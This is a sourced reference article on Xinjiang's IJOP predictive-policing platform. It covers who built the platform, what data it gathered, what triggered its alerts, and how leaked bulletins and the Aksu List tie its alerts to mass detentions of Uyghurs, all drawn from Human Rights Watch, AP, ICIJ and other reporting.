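# The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the predictive policing system of the Xinjiang police

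## How the Xinjiang police came to build the platform, 2014 to 2016

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP, 一体化联合作战平台) is the predictive policing system of the police in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. Predictive policing uses data to pick out people or places for attention before anyone knows of a crime. The IJOP combines records and sensor readings about Xinjiang's residents and flags some residents as suspicious for officials to investigate. Police elsewhere have tried such software, often to decide where to send patrols. In Xinjiang an alert could lead to detention without charge or trial, and from 2017 this happened to a great many people, most of them Uyghurs and other Muslims.

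Human Rights Watch first described the system in February 2018, in *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*. Its researchers worked from police procurement notices, official posts and interviews, and in May 2019 they published an analysis of the mobile app that officials use to send data to the platform and receive tasks from it. They did not gain access to the central system, the servers and analysis software behind the app. The history of how the police bought the IJOP therefore has gaps, and the main sources disagree about who wrote the analysis software.

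### Xinjiang and the Strike Hard Campaign

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Han Chinese, the majority in China as a whole, make up 36 percent of the region's population. The Communist Party took control of Xinjiang in 1949. According to a May 2019 New York Times investigation, *How China Uses High-Tech Surveillance to Subdue Minorities*, the party has long been wary of the Uyghurs because their culture and faith have inspired demands for self-rule and sometimes attacks on Chinese targets.

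In July 2009, rioting killed nearly 200 people in Urumqi, the regional capital, after images of a Uyghur lynched at a toy factory spread online. The best account of how officials interpreted the riots comes from three engineers who then worked for the Xinjiang government and spoke to the Associated Press (AP) for its investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). They said officials concluded in secret meetings that the police had missed the danger signs because they could not identify the people they regarded as separatists, terrorists and extremists. The police had databases, but nothing connected them. The government set out to merge data from banks, railways, phone companies and other sources into a central database, and officials demanded complete information on every suspicious person and their relatives going back three generations.

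There were more attacks in 2013 and 2014. The Turkistan Islamic Party, a militant group, claimed responsibility for an attack at Tiananmen Square in Beijing and for the bombing of a railway station in Urumqi hours after a visit by China's leader, Xi Jinping. Another bombing struck an Urumqi market in May 2014. Human Rights Watch cautions that the government tightly controls information about such violence, and that it is unclear how much foreign groups were involved.

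That same month the government launched the Strike Hard Campaign, officially against violent terrorism, but it reached much further in practice. Chinese law defines extremism so broadly that it can include an "abnormal" beard or a baby's name that sounds too religious.

Chen Quanguo became Party secretary of Xinjiang in August 2016, after leading Tibet. He brought with him the "convenience police station", a staffed street-corner post that forms part of a dense network. Kang puts the totals at more than 7,000 police outposts and nearly 100,000 new recruits. In a directive of August 2017, Chen demanded surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled". The New York Times found that spending on internal security in the region reached nearly $8.4 billion that year, six times the 2012 figure.

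Part of the money went to the political education camps, where officials hold people without charge or trial for indoctrination. The Chinese government calls them vocational training centres. Detainees have no right to a lawyer, and Human Rights Watch has documented the torture of some. There are only estimates of how many people the camps held. In February 2018 Human Rights Watch reported that tens of thousands had been sent there since about April 2016. By May 2019 it considered estimates of up to one million credible, and The New York Times reported a million or more. Kang's later figure of around a million covers prisons as well as camps. The estimates probably rose between 2018 and 2019 partly because information improved and partly because more people were detained.

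### Where the design came from

The idea of pooling police data was by then well over a decade old in China. Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the country's police, launched the Golden Shield project. The ministry planned a national network to carry information between police forces, shared platforms to consolidate it, and command centres to analyse it. In 2003 it also began to adopt intelligence-led policing, a model that British police had pioneered in the 1990s. Commanders who follow this model base their decisions on intelligence, so information has to pass quickly between analysts, chiefs and officers on the street. The engineers' account of 2009 suggests that Xinjiang's police were still far from working this way.

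A second influence was military. "Integrated joint operations" is a People's Liberation Army doctrine that depends on linking command posts, communications, computers and surveillance into one "system of systems". Human Rights Watch sees the doctrine's appearance in Xinjiang as a sign that the region's policing follows a military model. Stronger evidence than the shared name comes from Wang Pengda, an engineer at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned contractor that built the system. He wrote in an official blog post, quoted by The New York Times, that the company had designed its platform in the city of Kashgar to "apply the ideas of military cyber systems to civilian public security".

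The platform's core technique is data fusion, which links records from many sources to one person. China's national ID number makes this fairly easy. If a woman owns a car, has a bank account and visits a clinic, three offices keep files on her, none of them very revealing, and each file carries her ID number. A program can match that number to combine the files into one dossier, then add to it whenever she shows her card. The dossier also covers her phone and car, since she had to register both under her own name. Dossiers become fuller the more often people must show their cards, and Xinjiang's residents, who must show theirs at checkpoints, at petrol stations and when buying a knife, have to do so more often than other Chinese citizens.

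In 2019 The New York Times found that the region's databases were still not completely integrated, and that the authorities relied on hundreds of thousands of police officers, officials and neighbourhood monitors to gather and enter the data.

### CETC and the contracts

CETC grew out of the military laboratories that helped to build China's first nuclear bomb, satellite and guided missile. *China Tries Its Hand at Pre-Crime* (Oster, 2016), published in Bloomberg Businessweek in early March, reported that the Party had directed the company to develop software to collate data on ordinary citizens' jobs, hobbies and shopping and predict terrorist acts. Human Rights Watch says CETC announced this contract at a press conference in March 2016. However, its footnote leads back to Oster's article, which describes CETC's chief engineer, Wu Manqing, talking to reporters at a conference in December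 2015. The company may well have had the order by the end of that year.

The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau began posting procurement notices for the IJOP in August 2016, the month Chen was appointed. Human Rights Watch used these notices to identify the supplier as Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi, a wholly owned subsidiary of CETC. This ownership links the IJOP to the program Oster described.

Work on the platform had probably started before Chen arrived. *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, Healy's white paper for the surveillance research publication IPVM, cites a job advertisement that a contractor in Urumqi posted in 2018. According to the advertisement, in 2016 the regional Party committee required "accelerated construction" of the IJOP in 60 pilot counties, which suggests that construction had already begun.

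Kashgar Prefecture, in the south of the region, seems to have been among the first areas where the system was complete and in regular use. A New York Times reporter watched CETC demonstrate its Kashgar platform at an industry fair in late 2017. According to the demonstration, the platform drew on databases with 68 billion records, for a city of 720,000 people. That is about 94,000 records per inhabitant, although the databases may also cover travellers and people from outside the city.

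Another CETC company, Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering (HBFEC), developed the IJOP app. Human Rights Watch identified the developer from a copyright notice in the app and a digital certificate that matched the one in another of the firm's apps. The copyright notice is dated 2014 to 2016, so some of the code may be older than the procurement notices, but the dates could equally come from a general communications product that HBFEC built into the app. Officials in Karakax County held a training session on the app in February 2017. CETC owned HBFEC outright until that year, when it sold a majority stake and kept nearly 40 percent through two of its research institutes. Neither company answered a letter from Human Rights Watch, and CETC declined to comment to The New York Times.

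The role of Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, is less clear. CETC owns about 42 percent of it through subsidiaries. Human Rights Watch reports in a footnote that Hikvision won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment to the IJOP, citing a 2018 article in Foreign Policy. Healy compiled a long case against the company but could add only the contractor's advertisement, which mentions CETC and Hikvision as partners in "the overall project". Hikvision's other business in the region is much better documented. In 2017 the company signed five contracts with Xinjiang authorities, together worth about $275 million, to build camera networks and run them for years. One of them covers about 35,000 cameras in Moyu County and equipment for all 967 of the county's mosques. The IJOP takes in data from cameras, so footage from such networks may well have reached it, but the camera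 contracts don't prove that Hikvision had a contract for the platform itself.

Hikvision denies "any inappropriate actions in Xinjiang". It told Britain's surveillance camera commissioner, Fraser Sampson, that it does not control its devices once installers have them. Sampson rejected this because Hikvision operates the systems itself under the Xinjiang contracts. A former US ambassador whom the company hired to examine the five projects concluded that Hikvision had not knowingly committed abuses. The company has released only an excerpt of the ambassador's report.

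In May 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that the IJOP app used facial recognition by Face++, a brand of the Beijing company Megvii, to compare people's faces with their ID photos, a claim it has since withdrawn. Megvii had replied the day before publication that it had no relationship with the IJOP. On 27 May it added that, according to its access logs, nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the app's code. Human Rights Watch checked again and now accepts, in its *Corrections*, that the Face++ code was in the log-in function and did not work. It has also removed the company's name from its recommendations. Bloomberg reported that Megvii also said it had granted no licence for the app and did not know how its technology came to be there. The corrected Human Rights Watch text still describes a function for matching faces to ID photos but no longer attributes it to any company.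 The PDF edition of the 2019 report still contains the original claim.

### Landasoft and IBM

Kang reported in a 2025 investigation for AP that software from Landasoft, a Shanghai firm, powered the IJOP. Earlier published sources had pointed to CETC as the builder of the whole system. Landasoft had held a licence from IBM to sell i2, a program for police intelligence analysis, to Chinese police. By April 2015 it was exhibiting its own product at a closed-door fair in Xinjiang, where Nureli Abliz, one of the three government engineers, saw it. Landasoft had copied the product from i2, according to leaked emails and records, and one of its project managers wrote that "the platform is developed based on i2". The firm signed contracts with the Xinjiang police that autumn. Kang reports that the software combined data from a central police database into dossiers on much of the population and attached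 tags to people, such as one for having studied abroad.

If that is right, the police were buying the analysis software almost a year before the first IJOP notices appeared, and the copy leaked to AP is the closest look outsiders have had at the inside of the platform. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police state* (Kang, 2025) describes more than 20,000 internal Landasoft emails and a large database, which reporters tested by searching phone numbers and comparing the contents with public records. Sixteen former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers also gave interviews about how the system worked.

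Landasoft almost certainly worked for the police in Urumqi. The Intercept (2021) had earlier obtained an Urumqi police database produced by a Landasoft reporting tool, and linked the database to a product the firm markets as iTap. The Xinjiang Documentation Project, a research archive, holds a selection from more than 400,000 reports that people filed through the firm's "Report App" between April 2017 and April 2019. The Report App is a different program from the IJOP app, which HBFEC made. The Intercept's material and AP's emails both came through the freelance journalist Yael Grauer, so they are not fully independent of each other.

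It is still unclear how Landasoft's software relates to the contract held by CETC's subsidiary. The subsidiary may have supplied the overall platform and Landasoft the program that analysts used, which would not be unusual in a large government project. Or officials may have used the name IJOP loosely, for any system that showed them a list of names. Neither Human Rights Watch's description of the procurement notices nor Kang's quotations from the emails connect the two firms.

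Landasoft did not respond to AP. IBM said that it cut ties with the firm in 2014, knew of no dealings between Landasoft and the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, and had no record of selling i2 to the bureau. It also said that it has prohibited sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. The emails and marketing posts cited by AP suggest that IBM's Chinese agents made sales in Xinjiang, which IBM's own records might not show. On this evidence, IBM's link to the IJOP is that a former reseller copied its program. Nothing AP has published shows that IBM built or sold the platform.

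Much of the rest of AP's investigation concerns Chinese policing in general, such as IBM's work from 2009 with Huadi, a defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield. AP also found Oracle, Microsoft and VMWare products in Xinjiang's police and data systems, but this does not establish that the IJOP used them. Landasoft opened accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's cloud service in 2018. Amazon Web Services said that Landasoft used its service very little, and not for the software in the Xinjiang crackdown. Microsoft said that Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal and that any data it stored there is gone. The Xinjiang government told AP that it uses surveillance technology to prevent terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group.

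## What the platform collected and what triggered an alert, 2016 to 2017

Most of what outsiders know about how the IJOP worked comes from two Human Rights Watch studies, published in 2018 and 2019. The 2018 study included an interview with a man who had seen the platform's computer screens several times in a neighbourhood committee office. For the 2019 study, researchers reverse engineered the app that officials used.

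The app's first version dates from December 2016, and according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims* it was publicly available until it disappeared from app stores in 2018. Human Rights Watch analysed version 2.1.2.7762, released on 20 November 2017. In an interview published with the findings, Human Rights Watch (2019), its researcher Maya Wang recalled having at first only files of Chinese phrases, such as "religious atmosphere" and "package delivery", and not knowing how they fitted together. In late 2018 the organisation brought in Cure53, a Berlin security firm. The firm's staff spent ten days reading code reconstructed from the app, and altered a copy so they could open its screens one by one.

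Nobody on the project had a username, and they never connected to the servers, partly to avoid alerting whoever ran them. They could therefore see the forms that officials filled in and the headings under which alerts arrived, but not any real alerts or data about real people. Some screens would not open, including the page listing 36 suspicious "person types", so they relied on the code for these. A person who knew the app recognised the screenshots.

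Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) lists 24 findings and grades each by how strongly the code indicated a human rights violation: three "proven", one "evident", fifteen "assumed" and five "unclear". Most of the "assumed" findings are stronger than the word suggests, because the code clearly shows a form's fields and the doubt is about the form's purpose. That purpose could depend on how a label was translated. Cure53 took one set of fields, which the developers had labelled "radio", to be about car radios. Wang's team suspected that the label stood for a Chinese term meaning "picked" or "matched", and the 2019 study treats what are evidently the same fields as a form for checking vehicles picked out by the system. This reading is much more likely, because the fields include the driver's ID number and a search for contraband.

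### What went into the system

The platform collected data from cameras, some of which could recognise faces or see in the dark. The police placed some cameras at entertainment venues, supermarkets, schools and the homes of religious figures. Wifi sniffers picked up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also received licence plate and ID numbers from checkpoints, and data from the visitor systems of housing estates and schools with controlled entry.

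Some checkpoints had "data doors" that, without people realising, collected the MAC address of each passing phone, which identifies it on a network, and its IMEI number, which identifies the handset. The police could then recognise a person by phone as well as by face or ID card. A data door made by CETC stood at the entrance to the Aq Mosque in Urumqi in 2018. Officials' own phones seem to have worked as sensors too, because the app recorded the name, encryption and location of nearby wifi networks. Cure53 thought the police might use this data to map the region's networks and find weakly protected ones to break into, but nobody has established what the police did with it.

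The platform also drew on existing records. Official reports mention vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and legal records. The app itself shows that the platform also used data on electricity, petrol and parcels. Since July 2016, some petrol stations had required drivers to swipe their ID cards while a camera read the number plate, and the app's alerts show that this data reached the IJOP. The parcel data included who signed for a package, whether that person was the addressee, an X-ray image, and photographs of the contents.

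It is less clear how much the platform used data from other police databases. During the Strike Hard Campaign, the authorities collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. All of this could be linked to a person's ID number, but in 2018 Human Rights Watch could not say whether the IJOP used this data, or whether the platform had access to hotel, flight and train registrations.

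Officials typed in much of the remaining data. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 of them in work teams (fanghuiju) to visit households, and from October 2016 a campaign called "Becoming Family" also required officials to stay regularly in the homes of Turkic Muslims. Work team visits ranged from daily to once every two months, depending on how much the authorities trusted the family. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse the home stays. Two other apps, one for home visits and one for recording migrant workers, sent data to the platform, according to local government reports.

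An Urumqi businessman showed Human Rights Watch a form he had to complete for the IJOP in 2017. On it he had to state how many times a day he prayed, which mosque he attended and whether he had visited any of "26 countries" that the authorities considered sensitive. He also had to state whether he was a Uyghur and whether the authorities thought him trustworthy. Another question was whether the IJOP had already flagged him, so an earlier alert could be entered into the system again as new information about the same person.

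### How officials used the app

The app's main functions were collecting data, filing reports and carrying out investigative missions. To collect data, an official first chose the setting from a menu, such as a home visit, a street stop or a political education camp. The official then filled in a form with details including the person's height, blood type, religion and political affiliation. In some settings, including street stops and the camps, the official also had to record whether the person belonged to one of the 36 types.

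Officials filed reports on their own initiative about a person, vehicle, object or event they found suspicious. They described it, gave the location and could add photographs or a recording. The code contains an invented sample report, presumably for testing, about a man who had "repeatedly appeared in inappropriate locations" and showed strong religiousness. The sample suggests what the developers expected officials to write.

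The central system sent officials investigative missions. An official received an alert, visited the person or questioned relatives, filled in a feedback form and stated whether the case needed further investigation. The forms could also cover details beyond the original matter, including bank accounts, vehicles, relatives and the internet tools a person used. According to official and state media reports, officials had to act on the platform's leads the same day.

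The app also let officials look people up by name, ID number, address or utility account, and with a superior's approval they could open a "full profile". A work team's report from Tekes County in February 2018 describes a demonstration in which a local Party secretary chose a household at random and a technician immediately called up its coordinates and information about the family.

The platform also monitored the officials who used it. The app logged their location whenever they submitted information. A screen called "leader supervision" showed superiors their staff's progress on tasks, and another, "my score", rated each official's progress. Rating officials on completed tasks rewards them for finishing a form even if the information in it is false. One official wrote that colleagues had worked so hard to meet the platform's requirements that their eyes were red. Officials had reason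 to fear falling behind, since the Strike Hard Campaign also targeted those whom the authorities considered disloyal, and officials from ethnic minorities were especially at risk.

### What set off an alert

The 36 person types and the alerts covered many of the same suspicions, but an official chose a person type from a menu after meeting someone, whereas the central system sent the alerts to officials.

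Many alerts concerned movement. The system sent an alert when people moved into or out of the area of their hukou, their official household registration. The alert included their trajectory, the record of where they had been, and officials then had to find out why they had moved and whom they were with. Another alert covered "overdue" people, who had stayed abroad too long, although Chinese law sets no limit on a stay abroad. Officials questioned these people or their relatives, and searched the phones of the travellers they found. The person types also included anyone who had returned from abroad or had suddenly come home after a long absence.

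A person's relationships alone could trigger an alert. The app's "four associations" were links to a case under investigation, to a fugitive, to someone abroad or to someone under special watch. Cure53 found fields in these alerts for the number and length of contacts between people, and apparently for how often they had travelled together and where they had flown. The developers evidently expected phone and travel records to be available, though the field names alone don't prove that the police had such data for everyone. Other alerts flagged relatives of people who had left the country three days earlier or had just opened a new phone account.

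The IJOP also treated phones, ID cards and vehicles as suspicious when it lost track of them. It labelled them "off-grid" and sent an official to find out why. A work team reported in August 2017 that the platform had flagged villagers whose phones had stopped working because they had not paid the bill. People who had given up their smartphones were one of the person types. The possible explanations for a missing ID card show that the system's information was patchy. They include hospital, criminal detention and "political education", so the developers must have expected it to lose track of people the state was holding. Another is that the person has left Xinjiang, which suggests to Human Rights Watch that the IJOP was not connected to similar systems elsewhere in China.

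Some of the simplest alerts came from mismatched identities. According to Human Rights Watch, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, the app told a nearby official to find out why. The official could answer that the driver had borrowed, rented or bought the car. Similar alerts covered ID cards and phones. A mismatch could have much more serious consequences than an official's questions. A student whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said that an official rang her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had had her phone number. Her mother then bought a new SIM card with her son's ID card and used it to call Aylin. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son. Aylin's account does not establish that an IJOP alert led to the detentions.

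Only a few of the 36 types explicitly concern religion. These include unofficial imams, people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, and those who "collected money or materials for mosques with enthusiasm". Another type covers followers of the "Six Lines", which Human Rights Watch identifies as six religious scholars and intellectuals whom the authorities considered particularly threatening. Most of the other types could apply to anyone, such as people who had too many children, seldom used the front door, or declined to join activities organised by the Party. Some types, such as people who knew how to make explosives, have a plausible connection with violence, but most do not. Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system.

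The last large group concerned what people had on their phones. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, mostly foreign messaging services and virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and can get round censorship. WhatsApp, Telegram and Skype were on the list, and so was iMessage, which comes with every iPhone. Alerts under the code name "Operation 913" identified particular phones with forbidden software or content, though it is unclear how the system found them. Residents could not easily protect themselves, because nobody told them exactly what was forbidden. One former resident said that the police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone when he visited Xinjiang and asked for a receipt after he explained that it had come with the phone. She sent the receipt. Shortly afterwards they took him to a political education camp. (Zapya, a file-sharing app that became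 the subject of a mass investigation in 2017, was not among the 51.)

People whom the system recognised at a checkpoint, by face, ID card or phone, were labelled "matched" in the app, a separate category. The app then displayed one of three instructions contained in its code: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. The officer did not have to choose between them. These instructions were the most direct link between an alert and the use of force.

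Alim, a former detainee, may have been flagged by such a match. For a week after his release from a police detention centre, he could go anywhere. Then an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to a station, where they advised him to stay away from public places. When he objected that he had been free to move around until then, an officer told him that they updated the list every day.

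### An electricity alert from start to finish

If a household started using much more electricity than before, the central system, which held consumption data, marked the use as unusual. Neither the app nor the published research reveals the threshold. An official received an alert with the dates of the unusual use and the meter reading, and went to the address to ask about it.

The official then chooses a reason from a menu. The household may have bought new electrical goods or be renovating, the resident may be a farmer, or the resident may have cutting or welding tools, or other electrical equipment, with no reasonable domestic use. The official can also choose "other" or that there is no explanation, which makes the person suspicious. According to Cure53, the official can also enter the actual meter reading if the alert was a mistake.

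Finally, the official decides whether the police should carry out an "in-depth investigation" and, if so, gives a reason. The menu's references to tools, together with a person type for people who know welding and how to make explosives, point to a fear of home-made weapons. Cure53 suggested that a police force might defend such monitoring as a way to find indoor cannabis farms or cryptocurrency mining, but the menu mentions neither. An official could still visit a resident because of a new heater, and what happened next depended partly on whether the official found the resident's explanation convincing.

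### How predictive the system was

Human Rights Watch found that much of the IJOP appeared to follow simple conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. Wang called the system "crude and labor-intensive", while the Chinese authorities have described their systems in Xinjiang as sophisticated and precise. A rule of this kind detects something that has already happened, and it can predict violence only if behaviour such as borrowing a car helps identify who will commit it. Human Rights Watch judged that many of the behaviours the system picked out had no clear relationship to terrorism or extremism.

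James Mulvenon described the IJOP as a much more advanced system, a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment with artificial intelligence. In his account, it uses machine learning, in which software derives its own patterns from data. Mulvenon worked for SOS International, an intelligence and information technology contractor to several US government agencies, and helped verify the China Cables, secret Chinese documents from 2017 that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published.

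These accounts rest on different evidence, and neither is based on an examination of the central system. Human Rights Watch could examine how alerts reached officials and what happened next. This evidence makes a fixed rule a good explanation for the petrol alert, but it is weaker for the electricity alert, because a statistical model could produce the same message as a simple threshold. Human Rights Watch says it is unclear how far the central system used big data algorithms. Mulvenon was an authority on classified Chinese documents and on Chinese military and police strategy. The documents include four short bulletins on the daily use of the IJOP, but ICIJ quotes nothing from them about how the software chose people, and it calls the algorithm "as-yet-unknown". Mulvenon's description may reflect what the Chinese security services wanted to build more than what they had running in 2017.

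The claim about human judgment is also too strong for the process as a whole. Most forms in the app included a question for the official about whether the person seemed suspicious, and local authorities considered the platform's data alongside other information, such as a person's conduct at political study meetings. Mulvenon has a better case for the start of the process, where software selected the people officials should visit, and for checkpoints, where the officer received an instruction to carry out.

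In October 2016, a police researcher explained that if someone who usually bought 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly bought 15, officers would visit to check how the person was using it. If they found no problem, they would record this and lower the alert level. Accounts of the IJOP sometimes use this example to illustrate its methods, but the researcher was describing an unnamed "big data platform" in Jiashi County, Kashgar Prefecture, which may have been an early part of the IJOP or a separate local system. The method compares a person's purchases with their own past purchases, which is more flexible than a fixed rule but needs no machine learning.

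AP's later reporting on Landasoft, the Shanghai firm whose software it linked to the IJOP, also leaves open how the system flagged people. According to AP's story, as carried by The Denver Gazette, the firm's platform tagged hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists. One of AP's examples is a tag for having studied abroad, which requires only a record of the person's studies. Other tags could have come from a more complex calculation.

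The police wanted better predictions. A 2017 academic article by researchers linked to CETC and a special investigation unit of the Xinjiang police discussed how to judge the threat a person posed from patterns of electricity use. It also described an official list of 75 signs of religious extremism, including storing large amounts of food at home. In July 2017 CETC and its police partners opened a national laboratory in Urumqi for research on big data and security risks. Human Rights Watch took the laboratory's list of topics as a sign that the police hoped to learn people's daily habits from their phones and checkpoint records, and to predict resistance. By early 2018 the Xinjiang police had publicised more modest successes, saying the IJOP had helped them find a petty thief and someone involved in illegal financial dealings.

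## From alerts to mass detention, 2017 and 2018

Officials had to check each name flagged by the IJOP the same day and weigh the alert with other information about the person before sending anyone to a camp, but their instructions favoured detention. According to Human Rights Watch, two work teams reported that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken" into custody.

Two people told the organisation that they had seen the platform generate on-screen lists of people for the police to round up. One said that the police held those listed in a detention centre or a political education camp while investigating them, and that nobody knew how long this would take. The same person said that detainees could then be sent to prison or given more political education.

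China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in these detentions. Police officers and other officials alone decided whom to detain.

Some alerts had milder consequences. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), which draws on the leaked Urumqi police database, describes an IJOP order to investigate a WeChat group that offered free travel and included relatives of prisoners. Police picked up one Uyghur man who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. The officers wrote that they did not suspect him, but they confiscated his phone and arranged for an official to visit and watch his household. The apparent reason was that his sister had invited another couple to an online religious discussion group five months earlier; that couple was sent to a camp.

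### One week in southern Xinjiang

The best figures for how often an alert led to custody come from the four IJOP bulletins in the China Cables, which ICIJ published in November 2019. A Party security command issued the bulletins in June 2017, and Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, passed them on with handwritten instructions.

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang: Kashgar, Hotan, Aksu and Kizilsu. That week the platform gave local governments the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 (64 percent) to "education and training", meaning the camps, and placed 706 (3 percent) in criminal detention. They put another 2,096 (9 percent) under surveillance and listed 5,508 (23 percent) as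 "temporarily unable to be detained".

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | "Temporarily unable to be detained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 (68%) | none listed | 4,156 |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 (75%) | 542 | 237 |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 (28%) | 85 | 825 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 (55%) | 79 | 290 |
| Total given in the bulletin | 24,412 | 15,683 (64%) | 706 | 5,508 |

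This leaves 419 people, fewer than 2 percent, with no recorded outcome. Officials may have cleared some of them, but the gap could also be an error, because the prefecture figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total. The English translation also lists Kashgar twice in the last category, but one of the two figures, 825, must belong to Kizilsu, the only prefecture otherwise missing. In Kashgar, the 11,165 people in camps, the 4,156 whom officials could not detain and another 1,033 under surveillance add up to exactly the 16,354 flagged, so Kashgar did not report clearing anyone.

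The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that the authorities thought almost everyone the system identified was worth detaining. The figures support this, since 87 percent of those whom officials were able to detain went to a camp or into criminal detention.

The bulletin lists problems officials had when checking names, which probably explain most of the 5,508. Some of the people named had moved away, and some were dead but other people were still using their documents. Some phones and ID cards were being used by someone other than their owner. The bulletin also describes public officials and university students as "difficult to handle". The command let officials with no proven problem settle the matter with their employer and sign a guarantee. It prescribed "criticism and education guidance" for students, but the bulletin contains no similar provision for farmers or shopkeepers.

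The week may not have been typical, so multiplying its figures would not give a reliable estimate of a year's detentions. It began on the day of an inspection in Kizilsu, apparently by Zhu (the translation garbles the name). The inspection led to an order to send the southern prefectures more data and track what they did with it.

The bulletin also shows that the platform influenced how severely officials treated people. It attached tags to those it flagged, and officials had to choose between criminal detention, a camp, interrogation and "prevention and control" according to the tags' "harmful weights". A person with several tags, or belonging to a group of tagged people, was to receive harsher treatment. The command did not explain where the weights came from, which could have been a statistical model or a points table drawn up by hand.

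### Foreign ties, phone accounts and Zapya

The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), dated 16 June, concerned people with foreign ties. The platform had found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Of these, 637 had entered China since June 2016, and 75 were definitely still there, including 26 Turkish and 23 Australian citizens. A second list contained 4,341 people who had obtained documents from Chinese embassies and consulates. The police must therefore have had access to consular records, or at least to lists drawn from them.

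If officials could not rule out terrorism, the bulletin told them to deport Uyghurs with foreign citizenship who had given up their Chinese citizenship, and to send those who had not to a camp. Under the same condition, people on the second list were to be arrested at the border, or sent to a camp if they were already in China. None of these measures required evidence of terrorism. The instructions are a little narrower than ICIJ's description of the China Cables as containing explicit directives to arrest Uyghurs with foreign citizenship.

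Five days later, the command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) listed 4,122 people who had opened and closed phone accounts at least three times with the same ID card since September 2015. Local officials had to review each case and report any detentions within three days. The command said it had cut off 1,552 people under "9.13", presumably the "Operation 913" that appears in the app's code. It also claimed that fewer than ten people a day were still communicating across the border. That number is hard to believe for the whole of Xinjiang, and it may cover only some kinds of contact.

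The largest screening covered users of Zapya, a file-sharing app known in Chinese as Kuai Ya. The app sends files directly from one phone to another, which made it popular where internet service was poor. Its Beijing developer, DewMobile, encouraged users to download the Quran and share religious teachings. The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), from 29 June, counted 1,869,310 Uyghur users since July 2016, or about one Uyghur in six. The platform singled out 40,557 of them, about 2.2 percent, who belonged to particular groups and had "many harmful tags".

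The platform had already screened the almost 2 million users, although ICIJ wrote that the bulletin told local officials to do this. The officials had to investigate the 40,557 people one by one and report within three days. If they could not clear someone of suspicion, they had to put that person in "concentrated training" and keep investigating.

The groups show how little it took to come under suspicion. Nearly 4,000 of the people were "unauthorized imams", and more than 5,500 were associates of such imams. By far the largest category, with 26,602 people, concerned criminal detainees. It is unclear from the translation whether these were the detainees or people connected to them, but the second reading fits better, since officials would hardly need to find people already in custody. Only 32 entries concerned members of terrorist organisations, and it is again unclear whether these were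 the members or people connected to them.

How the police obtained the data on Zapya users is unknown. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs 'One by One' for Using a Mobile App* found no indication in the documents that DewMobile had cooperated, and the company did not answer ICIJ's questions. Police often searched phones by hand, but the count of nearly 1.9 million users over a year suggests that they also had an automatic source of data.

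### The Aksu List

The bulletins give totals, but a spreadsheet from Aksu Prefecture, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", records individual detentions. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent it to Radio Free Asia in late 2018, and the broadcaster passed it to Human Rights Watch, which published an analysis in December 2020. The spreadsheet names more than 2,000 people, about half of them women, whom officials detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. For each person it gives the date of detention, the facility or cell, the batch in which the IJOP picked them out, and a reason in a sentence or two. On the busiest day officials detained well over 100 people.

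The earliest dates are puzzling, because the Xinjiang police posted their first procurement notices for the IJOP only in August 2016. Police in Aksu may have been using an early version, or officials may have added the first detainees to the list afterwards.

Human Rights Watch tested the list in several ways. Uyghurs abroad who came from the area recognised 18 of the names as those of close relatives. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the list, 14 were linked to WeChat accounts, most of them apparently belonging to Uyghurs from Aksu. The source of the list had also sent audiovisual material from inside a detention facility, and its embedded coordinates pointed to a complex that researchers had already identified as a camp. Only two of nearly 200 ID numbers appeared on a public court blacklist, and a search for 20 people with recorded convictions found no verdicts, although China's database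 of verdicts is far from complete.

In the most persuasive check, researchers called a foreign phone number listed in the entry for a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, and reached her sister. The entry gives "links to sensitive countries" as the reason for Ms. T's detention and records four calls she received from that number in March 2017, with their length to the second. The sister said that police had interrogated Ms. T around the detention date on the list and had asked specifically about the sister, because she lived abroad. The sister had not been in direct contact with her family since. She later heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. She believed that Ms. T was there against her will.

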